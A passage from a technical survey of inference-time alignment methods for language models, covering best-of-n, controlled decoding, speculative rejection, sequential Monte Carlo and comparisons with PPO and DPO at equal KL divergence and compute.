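With 100 prompts per dataset, the standard errors are up to about 5 points, so the gains are clear but the differences between the two algorithms are not. The baseline was unselected responses, so we also can't tell how much of the gain depends on the Nash rule, since an ordinary maximum would have helped too. The Nash rule takes more computation, because 64 candidates require 2,016 comparisons instead of 64 scores.

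### When a tuned maximum does as well

If the operator can tune n on prompts like those in real use, plain best-of-n is hard to beat. Sriraman and Block note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n with a tuned n mostly did better than pessimism or needed fewer samples. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice, even over their own rule, unless the operator needs performance that doesn't fall as n grows.

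Lowering n also saves compute, while the alternatives generate a large batch and don't use it fully. Picking from the top eighth of 64 samples has a proxy win rate of 93 per cent, which best-of-16 slightly exceeds with a quarter of the samples. Using the larger batch to halve rare failures is worth the extra compute mainly when those failures are serious.

Another reason to switch is that the best n may vary from prompt to prompt in ways the operator can't predict. The top-n/M rule doesn't solve this, because it uses only the order of the scores. Pessimism and Best-of-Tails respond to the gaps between scores, which helps only if the size of those gaps is related to how reliable the reward model is on that prompt.

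An operator can test all of these rules on the same data. If a judge has graded all n candidates for a prompt, a rule's expected true reward on that batch is Σᵢ pᵢ r_true(x, yᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the rule picks candidate i. The comparison is fair only if the operator tunes n for the plain maximum as carefully as c, β or M for the other rule, and then measures both on prompts not used for tuning.

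## Scoring responses before they are finished

Best-of-n generates n complete responses and discards all but one, and the user sees nothing until the reward model has scored them. A 600-token essay at n = 16 requires generating 9,600 tokens. The responses can be generated in parallel, so the wait need not grow with n until the GPU runs out of memory. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, could fit at most 120 responses at once on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Best-of-480 would therefore need four GPUs, or four times as long on one.

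A decoder that can score unfinished responses can drop the poor ones early or steer a single response as it is generated. This requires a *prefix scorer*, a model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response.

### The value of an unfinished response

The natural target for a prefix scorer is the *value function*, which is the expected final reward if the reference policy writes the rest:

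V(x, y≤t) = E_{rest∼π_ref} [ r(x, y) ].

Here y≤t is the first t tokens of the response. If a partial response has three equally likely endings, with rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, its value is their average, 0.5. The value of a complete response is its reward.

Sampling many endings for every prefix would take far more compute than best-of-n, so Mudgal and colleagues instead train a model V̂ to predict the value. They call this method controlled decoding and train V̂ in two ways.

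*CD-FUDGE*, named after an earlier method, uses complete responses sampled from the reference policy. The model learns to predict each response's final reward from every prefix, by minimising

½ Σₜ ( V̂(x, y≤t) − r(x, y) )².

The mean minimizes expected squared error, so V̂ approaches the value function with enough data. But each prefix usually has only one ending, so the targets are noisy.

*CD-Q* uses the Bellman identity, which relates the value of a prefix to the values one token later:

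V(x, y≤t) = Σ_z π_ref(z | x, y≤t) V(x, y≤t, z).

At each position, training moves V̂ towards the right-hand side, which is computed from V̂'s current predictions. At the end of the response, the target is the actual reward. CD-Q averages over every possible next token, so the training responses can come from any source, but training requires the reference policy's next-token probabilities. When Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than CD-FUDGE's.

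### Steering every token

*Tokenwise sampling* uses the prefix scorer to change the probability of each next token z:

π(z | x, y≤t) ∝ π_ref(z | x, y≤t) exp( λ V(x, y≤t, z) ).

The decoder adds λ times a token's value to its logit, the number from which the language model computes the token's probability. With λ = 5, this multiplies the probability of a token with a value of 0.6, relative to one with a value of 0.4, by e ≈ 2.7. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives this formula as the general rule for token-level methods, which differ mainly in where the score comes from.

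The rule maximises λ times the expected value after the next token, minus the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. The proof is the same as for the tilted policy, with V in place of r. The normalising sum now runs over the vocabulary instead of all possible responses, so the decoder can compute it.

If V is exact, there is also a simple limit on the KL divergence of the whole response. The log-ratio of the two policies at each token is λ times the new value, minus the log of the average of exp(λV) over next tokens. By Jensen's inequality, that log is at least λ times the average value, which the Bellman identity equates with the value before the token. Each log-ratio is therefore at most λ times the rise in value. These rises add up to the final reward minus the prompt's starting value, so

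KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ λ ( E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ).

Tokenwise sampling with exact values therefore never does worse than the reference policy on the KL-regularised objective with β = 1/λ, but it does not generally maximise that objective.

### Why per-token control misses the best policy

Suppose the reference policy starts its response with A or B, with equal probability. Responses that start with A always have a reward of 1, while those that start with B have a reward of 0 or 2, equally often. Both openings have a value of 1, so tokenwise sampling still chooses each with equal probability at every λ.

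The tilted policy with β = 1 starts with B 61 per cent of the time, because it can favour the better ending later. Its average reward is 1.46 at a KL divergence of 0.22 nats. Tokenwise sampling, with λ set to give the same divergence, has an average reward of 1.43. The reward is lower because V is calculated as if the reference policy will write the rest of the response, but the decoder will keep favouring tokens with higher V.

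To reproduce the tilted policy exactly, the decoder needs the *soft value function*,

V_soft(x, y≤t) = β log E_{rest∼π_ref} [ exp(r(x, y)/β) ].

Under the tilted policy, a prefix's probability is proportional to its reference probability times the expectation inside this logarithm. Using V_soft with λ = 1/β therefore gives every next token its correct probability under that policy. In the example, the soft values of A and B are 1 and 1.43. *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the plain expectation as a simplification of this function.

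As β falls, the soft value approaches the reward of the best possible ending. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains a scorer to predict that reward. This target suits a decoder that always takes the highest-scoring token, but the best ending may be very unlikely under the reference policy.

### Selecting one block at a time

Blockwise best-of-K uses the prefix scorer less often:

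1. Draw K continuations of M tokens each from the reference policy.
2. Score the response so far with each continuation added, and keep the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat until the chosen continuation ends the response.

At the same K, this method generates about as many tokens as best-of-K, but the user can read the first M tokens as soon as the decoder has chosen them. Mudgal and colleagues also found that the method could match best-of-K's reward with up to ten times fewer samples.

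The cost is a higher KL divergence. A response's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its blocks, each conditional on the text before it. Given that text, choosing a block is ordinary best-of-K, so its expected log-ratio is at most log K − (K − 1)/K. Adding up the blocks gives the bound that Beirami and colleagues prove:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ E_{y∼π} [ ⌈|y|/M⌉ ] · ( log K − (K − 1)/K ).

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response y, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up. The expectation is over responses from the blockwise policy, so a scorer that gives long answers higher scores also raises the bound. The bound holds however the decoder obtains its partial scores.

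For K = 8, each block contributes at most 2.08 − 0.875 ≈ 1.20 nats. A 128-token response in blocks of 32 has four blocks, so the total is at most about 4.8 nats.

| Block length M | Blocks in 128 tokens | KL bound (nats) | Largest possible increase in a response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 1.20 | 8 times |
| 64 | 2 | 2.41 | 64 times |
| 32 | 4 | 4.82 | 4,096 times |
| 16 | 8 | 9.64 | 16.8 million times |

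Selecting from K candidates can make a block at most K times as likely, and these factors multiply across blocks. With four blocks, blockwise best-of-8 could raise the probability of a dangerous response from one in a million to as much as 4,096 in a million if the scorer favours it at every step. An operator who relies on a small n to limit rare failures loses most of that protection.

The KL bound is loose for very short blocks. At M = 1 it is 154 nats, although eight draws of a single token will often be identical. A better estimate is the sum of d_K(ε) over the blocks, where ε is the reference policy's probability of the chosen block given the text before it.

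Whether blockwise selection is worth the extra divergence depends on how accurate the scorer is. Suppose the reward is the sum of four independent, normally distributed contributions, one from each block. With exact scores, blockwise best-of-8 raises the average reward by 2.85 standard deviations, compared with 1.42 for ordinary best-of-8. Best-of-n would need about 335 samples to reach the same KL bound and would gain about 2.9, so blockwise selection does almost as well with far fewer samples. But if the scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with the true contributions, the blockwise gain would fall to 1.42 with no reduction in KL divergence.

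In practice, prefix scorers can be inaccurate. On test pairs from Anthropic's dialogues, Mudgal and colleagues' scorers picked the preferred response 63 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the reward model that supplied their training targets. Both saw complete responses, so the scorers were less accurate than the reward model even when they didn't have to judge partial responses. Shorter blocks also gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence in these dialogues.

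*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) trained a value function for Llama3-8B-Instruct on ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The function's predictions were not a meaningful estimate of the final reward, and controlled decoding with it did no better than the unmodified model. The same architecture had worked with responses from Qwen-3-8B. Before using a prefix scorer, an operator should therefore complete a few hundred held-out prefixes several times each and compare the average reward for each prefix with the scorer's prediction.

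### Reward models on unfinished text

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* why an ordinary reward model, which lacks this training, can fail when applied to fragments. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only complete responses, so the scores of fragments don't affect it. A reward model could fit the data perfectly and still score every unfinished response as zero. Tokenwise sampling with such a model would follow the reference policy until the last token.

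The theorem shows that training doesn't constrain the scores of fragments, but those scores may still be useful in practice. Reward models are fine-tuned language models, and they often generalise to partial text. However, they may penalise a good answer for stopping mid-sentence, or reward a polite opening to a poor answer.

Rashid and colleagues address this by also training the reward model on fragments. They cut both responses in each pair to the same length and assume that the preferred response's fragment is also the better one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two fragments' scores then gives the probability that a response starting with one is preferred to a response starting with the other. The labels for short fragments are necessarily noisy, since a good and a bad answer may start with the same words. The resulting policy also differs from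 the tilted policy for whole responses. Each token's probability is proportional to the ratio of two tilted policies, one for fragments that include the token and one for fragments that stop just before it.

Another approach is to build the reward from individual tokens. In an *autoregressive reward model*, which *UniARM* (2026) describes, the reward is a sum of log-probabilities from a second language model π_θ:

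r(x, y) = Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y<t).

Next-token probabilities must add up to one, so the model can't shift a fragment's score arbitrarily without changing the scores of complete responses. To generate text, the decoder multiplies each token's reference probability by a power of its probability under π_θ, then rescales the products to add up to one.

This also takes little compute. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that each new token needs only one pass through each model, whereas some earlier methods completed a full response for every candidate token. The paper also proves that this kind of reward model can guide the decoder to any policy that an ordinary reward model could produce under the KL-regularised objective. But the proof shows only that a suitable reward model exists, and training on a limited set of comparisons may not find it. *LLMdoctor*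 (2026) derives token-level rewards from changes in the large model's behaviour on preference data, and uses them to train a smaller model that guides the large one.

### Stopping weak responses early

Early rejection makes a more modest demand on the scorer, which only has to identify responses that are unlikely to win. Sun and colleagues' *speculative rejection* starts with far more responses than the GPU could hold to the end:

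1. Generate all the responses in parallel until memory is nearly full.
2. Score the unfinished responses with an ordinary reward model.
3. Stop a fixed fraction of them, starting with the lowest-scoring.
4. Continue with the rest, and repeat whenever memory runs short.
5. Return the finished response with the highest reward.

Suppose a decoder starts 64 responses of 128 tokens and stops half of the remaining responses after 32, 64 and 96 tokens. It generates 3,840 tokens, about as many as best-of-30, instead of the 8,192 it would need to finish all 64.

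In one example, Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses and compared their scores after 256 tokens with their final scores. Stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved 85.5 per cent of the tokens. However, that threshold cannot be known in advance, and the correlation between early and final scores varies from prompt to prompt.

On AlpacaFarm instructions, speculative rejection with Llama-3-8B on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match at similar latency. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version, whose shorter responses leave less time for rejection.

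GPT-4-Turbo also compared the responses with those of best-of-120. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3,840 | 77.2% | 57.9% | 54.0% |
| Speculative rejection | 73.3% | 77.9% | 58.8% |

The experiments used 100 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 4 to 5 points. It is unclear why an approximation to best-of-n would beat best-of-3,840 by 20 points, as it did on Llama-3-8B. The results are stronger evidence that early rejection preserves quality than that it improves quality.

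Sun and colleagues do not report KL divergence, but the best-of-n bound still applies. If the decoder starts b responses, it returns one of b independent draws. The probability that it returns a response from a given set is at most the probability that at least one draw falls in the set, which is 1 − (1 − p)^b if the set has probability p under the reference policy. When rewards are continuous, best-of-b reaches this limit at every p for the set of highest-reward responses with total probability p. Therefore, no other way of choosing among b draws can have a higher KL divergence than best-of-b, whose divergence is log b − (b − 1)/b, or 7.5 nats for b = 5,000.

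Early rejection reduces the compute needed for a large n, but not the risk of overoptimizing the reward model. If true reward peaks at n = 50 with a given reward model, starting with thousands of responses will probably still select for that model's errors.

### Accepting text one segment at a time

In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to avoid awkward fragments by choosing where to cut the response. Their method, CARDS, ends a segment when the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. This entropy tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and high at the start of a new one, so the segments are more likely to be complete units of meaning. In tests on Anthropic's dialogues, an ordinary reward model scored these segments more accurately than fragments of fixed length.

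CARDS draws one segment at a time and accepts it with probability

min( 1, exp( (r − τ)/β ) ),

where r is the reward of the response so far and τ is a threshold that rises as the response grows. If it rejects the segment, it draws another from the same point.

The next table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. ARGS applies an ordinary reward model to every candidate token, and TreeBoN combines best-of-n with tree search over segments.

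| Method | Language-model calls per response | Reward-model calls per response | Minutes per 100 responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 | 7.65 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 | 7.85 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96.2 | 7.89 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 | 8.30 |

CARDS's saving in total computation is more convincing than its saving in time. It took 68 per cent less time than best-of-20, but both methods took a little over 50 milliseconds per model call, which suggests that the 20 draws ran one after another. In a single batch, the draws would need only 128 generation steps, so best-of-20 might well be faster than CARDS. Li and colleagues acknowledge that segments of varying length are hard to process in batches.

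The reward column comes from the same reward model that guided the selection. In GPT-4 ratings, CARDS scored 6.28 and best-of-20 scored 5.80. With a Mistral model, the reward gap was much larger, at 12.49 against 7.61, but the GPT-4 ratings were close, at 7.65 and 7.45.

Li and colleagues give no KL figures for CARDS either. As with rewind-and-repeat, a segment that passes with average probability w adds at most log(1/w) nats. The call counts imply about six segments per response and 6.5 draws per segment, which gives a rough upper limit of 11 nats, compared with 2.05 for best-of-20. The true figure could be much lower, so an evaluator should measure it before comparing the two methods on a KL chart.

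### Drafting with a smaller model

A small model can also write the candidates while the large one checks them. In ordinary *speculative decoding*, the large model checks several drafted tokens in one pass and corrects them so that the output follows the large model's distribution exactly. This speeds up a single response, but the advantage shrinks or disappears when the GPU is already processing a large batch.

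Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, combine drafting with soft best-of-n. The small model π_S drafts n versions of the next reasoning step. The decoder adjusts each version's reward to

r̃ = r + β log( π_ref / π_S ),

then applies soft best-of-n with weights exp(r̃/β). The added term corrects for the fact that the small model wrote the draft: multiplying π_S by exp(r̃/β) gives π_ref exp(r/β), the tilted policy's weight. If the chosen draft's adjusted reward is below a threshold, the large model writes n versions itself and the decoder picks from those.

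The tests used mathematics and science questions and a reward model trained to score individual reasoning steps. The method took 17 to 28 per cent less time per answer than soft best-of-n using only the large model. It accepted 77 to 92 per cent of the drafted steps. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and n = 16, accuracy was about 3 per cent lower in relative terms. The method sometimes rejected a correct step only because the large model would have worded it differently.

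An earlier method, reward-guided speculative decoding, checks only the reward of each draft. It accepted at least 95 per cent of drafts, so its accuracy was close to that of the small model that wrote them.

Geuter and colleagues also prove that, for a single step without the threshold, the distribution comes within any chosen KL divergence of the tilted policy if n is large enough. At their settings, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the theorem guarantees a divergence within 1 nat only with more than 10¹⁷ drafts, which is impractical, even if the two models are identical. The experiments are better evidence, but they don't cover dialogue.

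### Correcting the scorer's mistakes

Small scoring errors can compound over a long response. If errors inflate the probability of each token on some path by 2 per cent, a 200-token response on that path becomes about 52 times as likely as it should be. Moitra, Risteski and Foster (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that this compounding can make standard decoding fail badly even when the errors seem harmless. Their algorithm, VGB, moves at random through the tree of possible prefixes, adding or deleting text with probabilities that depend on the language model and the scorer. They prove that this backtracking makes VGB more robust to scoring errors.

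*Sequential Monte Carlo* corrects errors by keeping many unfinished responses, called particles. At each step it does the following:

1. Extend every particle with text from the reference policy.
2. Weight each one by ψ(new prefix)/ψ(old prefix), where ψ is a *twist function* that estimates the average of exp(r/β) over possible endings.
3. Draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.

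Once a response is complete, the actual exp(r/β) replaces the estimate. Multiplying the weights along a response cancels the intermediate estimates and leaves only the final reward. A poor twist function therefore wastes particles, but with enough of them the result still approaches the tilted policy.

In the earlier example with openings A and B, suppose the twist function wrongly gives both openings a score of e. The particles then stay evenly split after the first token. The final weights are 1 for responses that start with A, 2.72 for B with the good ending, and 0.37 for B with the bad ending. Resampling with these weights raises B's share to 61 per cent, which is its share under the tilted policy. If the twist function is constant until the end, the method reduces to soft best-of-n.

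*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) introduces a way to learn twist functions for language models and measures the sampler's KL divergence from its target in both directions. Recent work extends the approach to discrete diffusion models, which produce a whole text over several rounds of refinement. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) learns the twist function in advance instead of estimating it by repeated sampling during generation. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) starts from a 2020 result that identifies the twist functions that minimise the variance of the weights. These functions also determine the best rule for proposing new text.

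Blockwise selection can show the start of a response before the rest is written. Neither kind of correction allows this, because VGB may delete words after the user has read them, and sequential Monte Carlo can't choose a response until its particles are complete.

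## Comparing sampling with PPO, DPO and other training methods

Decoding methods use extra compute on every request, whereas training uses it once. Which approach is better depends on what the comparison holds equal.

### PPO, DPO and IPO

*PPO* (proximal policy optimisation) optimises the KL-regularised objective directly. At each step it draws responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, subtracts β times the log-ratio to the reference policy, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A clipping rule limits how far one step can move the probabilities. PPO takes a lot of memory because it loads the policy, a critic that predicts reward, the reward model and the reference policy at the same time (*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, 2025). *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) lists several newer variants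 that drop the critic, including GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt.

*DPO* does without a separate reward model. Solving the tilted-policy formula for the reward gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared under the Bradley-Terry model, so DPO can train the policy on preference pairs by minimising the average of

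−log σ(βh), where h = log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The loss keeps shrinking as h grows, so DPO can push the two probabilities apart without limit on pairs it already ranks correctly. *IPO* (identity preference optimisation) instead minimises (h − 1/(2β))², which is smallest at a finite gap. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit.

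DPO and IPO normally learn from a fixed dataset. Their online versions sample two responses from the current model and use a reward model to choose between them, which makes the comparison with best-of-n fairer.

### What to hold equal

Comparing methods at equal KL divergence from the reference policy shows which has the higher win rate, but does not account for the compute each method uses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the comparison can include best-of-n, even though it does not change the model's weights, because an evaluator can still measure its divergence.

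A comparison at equal inference compute gives best-of-n and the trained model the same budget per prompt. With one sample, best-of-n is just the reference policy, so any useful training beats it. With a larger budget, the trained model can use best-of-n too, or the operator can run a bigger model. Nakano and colleagues found that some sampling was usually an efficient use of compute but too much was not, and chose 4 samples for their 760-million-parameter model, 16 for 13 billion and 64 for 175 billion.

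A comparison at equal total cost adds the training run and spreads it over all the prompts the system will serve.

Suppose a trained model has a win rate of 79 per cent at 6 nats, and training it took as much compute as generating 100,000 responses. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the proxy reward has a correlation of 0.61 with the true reward, best-of-n has a win rate of about 94 per cent at the same KL, but it needs about 1,100 samples per prompt. With one sample per prompt, its win rate is 50 per cent. Matching the trained model's 79 per cent takes n = 16, or 15 extra responses per prompt. Ignoring the compute used for scoring, training therefore uses less compute in total after about 6,700 prompts.

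### The controlled-decoding experiments

Mudgal and colleagues made the most detailed comparison at equal KL in 2024. They compared best-of-K and their own token-by-token and blockwise decoders with PPO, online DPO and online IPO. For each training method, they trained several models with different penalties to trace a curve. They looked only at divergences below 10 nats. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the reference policy was PaLM 2-XXS, Google's smallest model at the time.

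The reported KL figures for best-of-K and the blockwise decoders are upper bounds, so the charts may make sampling look less efficient than it was, especially with short blocks.

One test used response length in online conversations as the reward, which can be measured exactly and so avoids reward model error. Blockwise selection with the CD-Q prefix scorer and K = 6 gave about the same length and KL as best-of-50, with roughly an eighth of the samples. The similar KL is consistent with the upper bounds, which are 2.93 nats for best-of-50 and 0.96 nats per block for K = 6, and so roughly match for responses of about three blocks. Both methods had a better trade-off between length and KL than every trained model, and even token-by-token control beat DPO and IPO.

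In the test on helpfulness and harmlessness, all the methods used a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogues, but the prompts came from Reddit conversations. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the responses against those of the reference policy. Best-of-K had the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, followed by the blockwise decoders, which clearly beat PPO and IPO. Token-by-token control gained little over the trained models. Blockwise selection no longer kept up with best-of-K, probably because helpfulness is harder to predict from a partial response than length is. On Reddit summaries, best-of-K again came first, followed by blockwise CD-Q and then IPO.

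The trade-off looked worse with shorter blocks in the dialogue test, perhaps partly because the KL bound becomes looser as blocks get shorter. The researchers didn't try blocks longer than 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-K would have disappeared.

Selecting for helpfulness alone made responses longer. Adding a length penalty at decoding time kept the length unchanged but lowered the win rate. A trained model would need a new training run for each such mixture of objectives. The CD-Q scorer also worked with new reference policies without retraining. It roughly matched best-of-K on PaLM 2-S in the length test and on PaLM 2-XS in the dialogue test.

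### Sampling from a trained model

Mudgal's group also ran blockwise selection on a DPO model. With K = 8, it had about the same win rate as K = 32 on the original reference policy, so starting from the DPO model reduced the number of samples needed by three-quarters. They estimated that both systems had a KL divergence of about 5 nats from the reference policy. In the combined system, DPO and selection each contributed 2.5 nats.

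Adding the two figures is an approximation, and I suspect it understates the combination's KL divergence. The correct sum uses the DPO model's log-ratio averaged over the *selected* responses. Selection favours high-reward responses, whose probability DPO has already raised, so that average is likely to exceed 2.5. In an idealised case with normally distributed rewards, where each stage uses its 2.5 nats purely to raise reward, each shifts the average reward by √5 standard deviations. The total shift is then 2√5, and the KL divergence, which is half its square, is 10 nats instead of 5. The saving in samples doesn't depend on this calculation.

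With a fixed number of samples, the better method depended on the task. In the length test, blockwise selection from the reference policy beat best-of-K from a DPO model at K = 4, 8 and 16, and its lead grew with K. In the dialogue test, blockwise selection and best-of-K performed equally well at K = 4 when both started from a DPO model.

More recent work also finds gains from combining best-of-n sampling with training. *Online Preference Alignment* reports that best-of-5 sampling significantly improved a DPO model's results on AlpacaEval 2.0. According to the textbook, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often apply techniques related to best-of-n to extensively trained models.

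Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n doesn't always help. In WebGPT, the combination brought little improvement over best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that both methods exploit the same errors in the reward model, and that reinforcement learning makes the samples less varied, which leaves less to choose from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same main title as the textbook, also warns that selection can worsen reward hacking. Anyone who trains and selects with the same reward model should therefore choose n again for the trained model. Using a different reward model for selection may be safer.

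### WebGPT and AlpacaFarm

In WebGPT, best-of-64 won 68 per cent of comparisons against the reference model, and PPO won 58 per cent. If the Bradley-Terry model held, best-of-64 would beat the PPO model in about 61 per cent of direct comparisons.

Best-of-64 used 64 times as much inference compute, and the extra attempts were unusually valuable in this task because each could visit different websites and the reward model could then score what it had found. The reward model was also trained mostly on outputs from the reference model and best-of-n, so it may have been more reliable on those than on the PPO model's answers. Much of the advantage that reinforcement learning first seemed to have over the reference model disappeared once the researchers tuned the reference model's training and temperature.

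In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found the opposite order. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions, collected human preferences on its responses, and trained a reward model for both PPO and best-of-n. Crowdworkers then compared the methods' responses to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's Davinci003.

| Method | Human win rate against Davinci003 | Samples per prompt |
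|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 44.3% | 1 |
| Best-of-16 | 51% | 16 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7% | 1,024 |
| PPO | 55.1% | 1 |

PPO's lead of 4.4 points over best-of-1,024 is suggestive but not conclusive, because the standard errors are about 1.7 points. PPO used only one sample per prompt, so it would be better at equal inference compute even if the two had tied. The study doesn't establish which was better at equal KL.

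Both methods also made the responses much longer. Responses averaged 278 characters from the reference policy, 565 from best-of-16, and about 500 to 680 from PPO, depending on how long it was trained. The crowdworkers preferred the longer of two responses 62 per cent of the time, so length may account for part of both gains.

The source of the preferences changed the ranking. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the training labels and judged the results, best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the crowdworkers, and win rates kept rising with more optimisation. The researchers traced most of this to label noise. Best-of-n kept improving as n grew when there was no noise or when 17.5 per cent of the labels were flipped, but it eventually got worse when 25 per cent were flipped. A comparison that uses clean synthetic labels can therefore make large-n sampling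 look better than it would be with human data.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports the most direct recent test on dialogue, using Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. One trained model scored helpfulness, r, and another scored harm, c. Best-of-n picked the response with the highest r − λc, with λ chosen on a small set of prompts so that average harm met a fixed limit. The paper compared this with two training methods, Safe-RLHF, which applies reinforcement learning under the same kind of limit, and SafeDPO, a DPO-style version.

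Separate models judged the helpfulness and harm of Llama's responses to 1,024 prompts, and Safe-RLHF had the best combination of the two. Best-of-n was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe-RLHF first and rated best-of-n and SafeDPO about equal. The token-by-token decoders did badly. CD-Q was the best of them, but the model judges scored them all as less helpful than the reference policy. These results seem to support Mudgal's finding that token-by-token control gains little on dialogue.

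*Sample, Don't Search* compares methods at equal inference compute. Its decoder, QAlign, repeatedly cuts the current response at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts the result with probability

min( 1, exp[(r_new − r_old)/β] × |y_old|/|y_new| ),

where |y| is the response's length. Over many rounds the responses approach the tilted policy, and the decoder returns the most common answer. Using Tülu 3 8B, an open model with supervised fine-tuning only, QAlign made fewer errors on average than the DPO version of the same model, which took a majority vote over its samples. The tests covered mathematics, factual knowledge and precise instructions, so they say less about conversation. Plain best-of-n was also less accurate than QAlign, and it suffered from overoptimisation at large n.

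Li and colleagues let the model revise its responses. It samples several, writes a critique comparing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and uses the critique to write new ones. After two rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with only supervised fine-tuning outscored Meta's fully trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on nearly all of the benchmarks. This shows that a model without preference training can catch up through decoding alone. It isn't a clean comparison of decoding with training, however, because the revision method used far more inference compute and Meta had trained its model on different data with different rewards.

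The ranking of training methods also changes as KL grows. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at similar, low KL on Anthropic's dialogues. With further training, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell, even as DPO became more accurate on held-out preference pairs. GRPO's win rate kept rising over the range tested. A claim that best-of-n beats training is therefore incomplete without the training method and the range of KL.

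*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares inference compute for image generation using an *exchange rate*, the smallest n at which best-of-n from the original model is as accurate as one sample from the model trained with reinforcement learning. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 new prompts, the exchange rate was 7.5 with a perfect selector, which finds a correct image whenever the samples include one. With an ordinary vision-language model as the selector, even 32 samples weren't enough to match the trained model.

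The average combines very different results for prompts that specified a position and prompts that did not. On the four-fifths that did not, best-of-16 with the ordinary selector was about as good as one image from the trained model. On prompts that did, such as those asking for one object to the left of another, people found a correct image among eight samples 52 per cent of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92 per cent of the time. The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the original model missed in 128 attempts, though the original model solved half of those with 1,024 attempts.

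The result depended on the judge here too, and each automatic judge favoured the method that had used something similar to it. In human evaluations, best-of-16 trailed by 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. In the first check, the gap was about twice as large when measured by a detector similar to the training reward, and there was no gap when measured by a vision-language judge similar to the selector.

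Sampling depends on the reference policy's coverage, so it can't realistically catch up with training on some tasks that need responses the policy almost never gives. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that sampling would need between a million and a hundred million samples to match reinforcement learning at writing programs that draw pictures, compared with 100 to 1,000 in an earlier study of mathematics. The estimate extends fitted lines far beyond the data, and the baseline model had already had a little reinforcement learning, so only the rough size of the number is informative.

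### Is sampling better per nat?

In most direct tests, best-of-n sampling achieves a higher win rate than trained models at the same small KL divergence. Mudgal's experiments point the same way, as do those of Gao and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect. Theory also predicts this result, because when the reward model is the judge, best-of-n is within a percentage point of the highest win rate possible at a given KL, so a trained model can at best roughly match it.

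According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), earlier experiments found that the reward gained by either method grows roughly as the square root of KL. If so, the methods differ mainly by a constant factor, and a method with half the constant needs four times the KL for the same gain.

To see where the extra KL goes, we can split it in two. Let π(y|r) be the distribution of a policy's responses among those with reward r. For a single prompt,

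KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(rewards under π ‖ rewards under π_ref) + E_{r∼π} [ KL( π(y|r) ‖ π_ref(y|r) ) ].

The expectation at the end measures changes in the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses. It is zero for best-of-n, but training can make it large. Suppose a trained model has the same distribution of rewards as best-of-4, and so the same 80 per cent win rate, but it starts every response with a phrase that the reference policy uses 5 per cent of the time, regardless of quality. Always using the phrase adds log 20 ≈ 3 nats to the KL divergence, raising it from 0.64 to 3.6 nats. At 3.6 nats, best-of-n would have a proxy win rate of 99 per cent.

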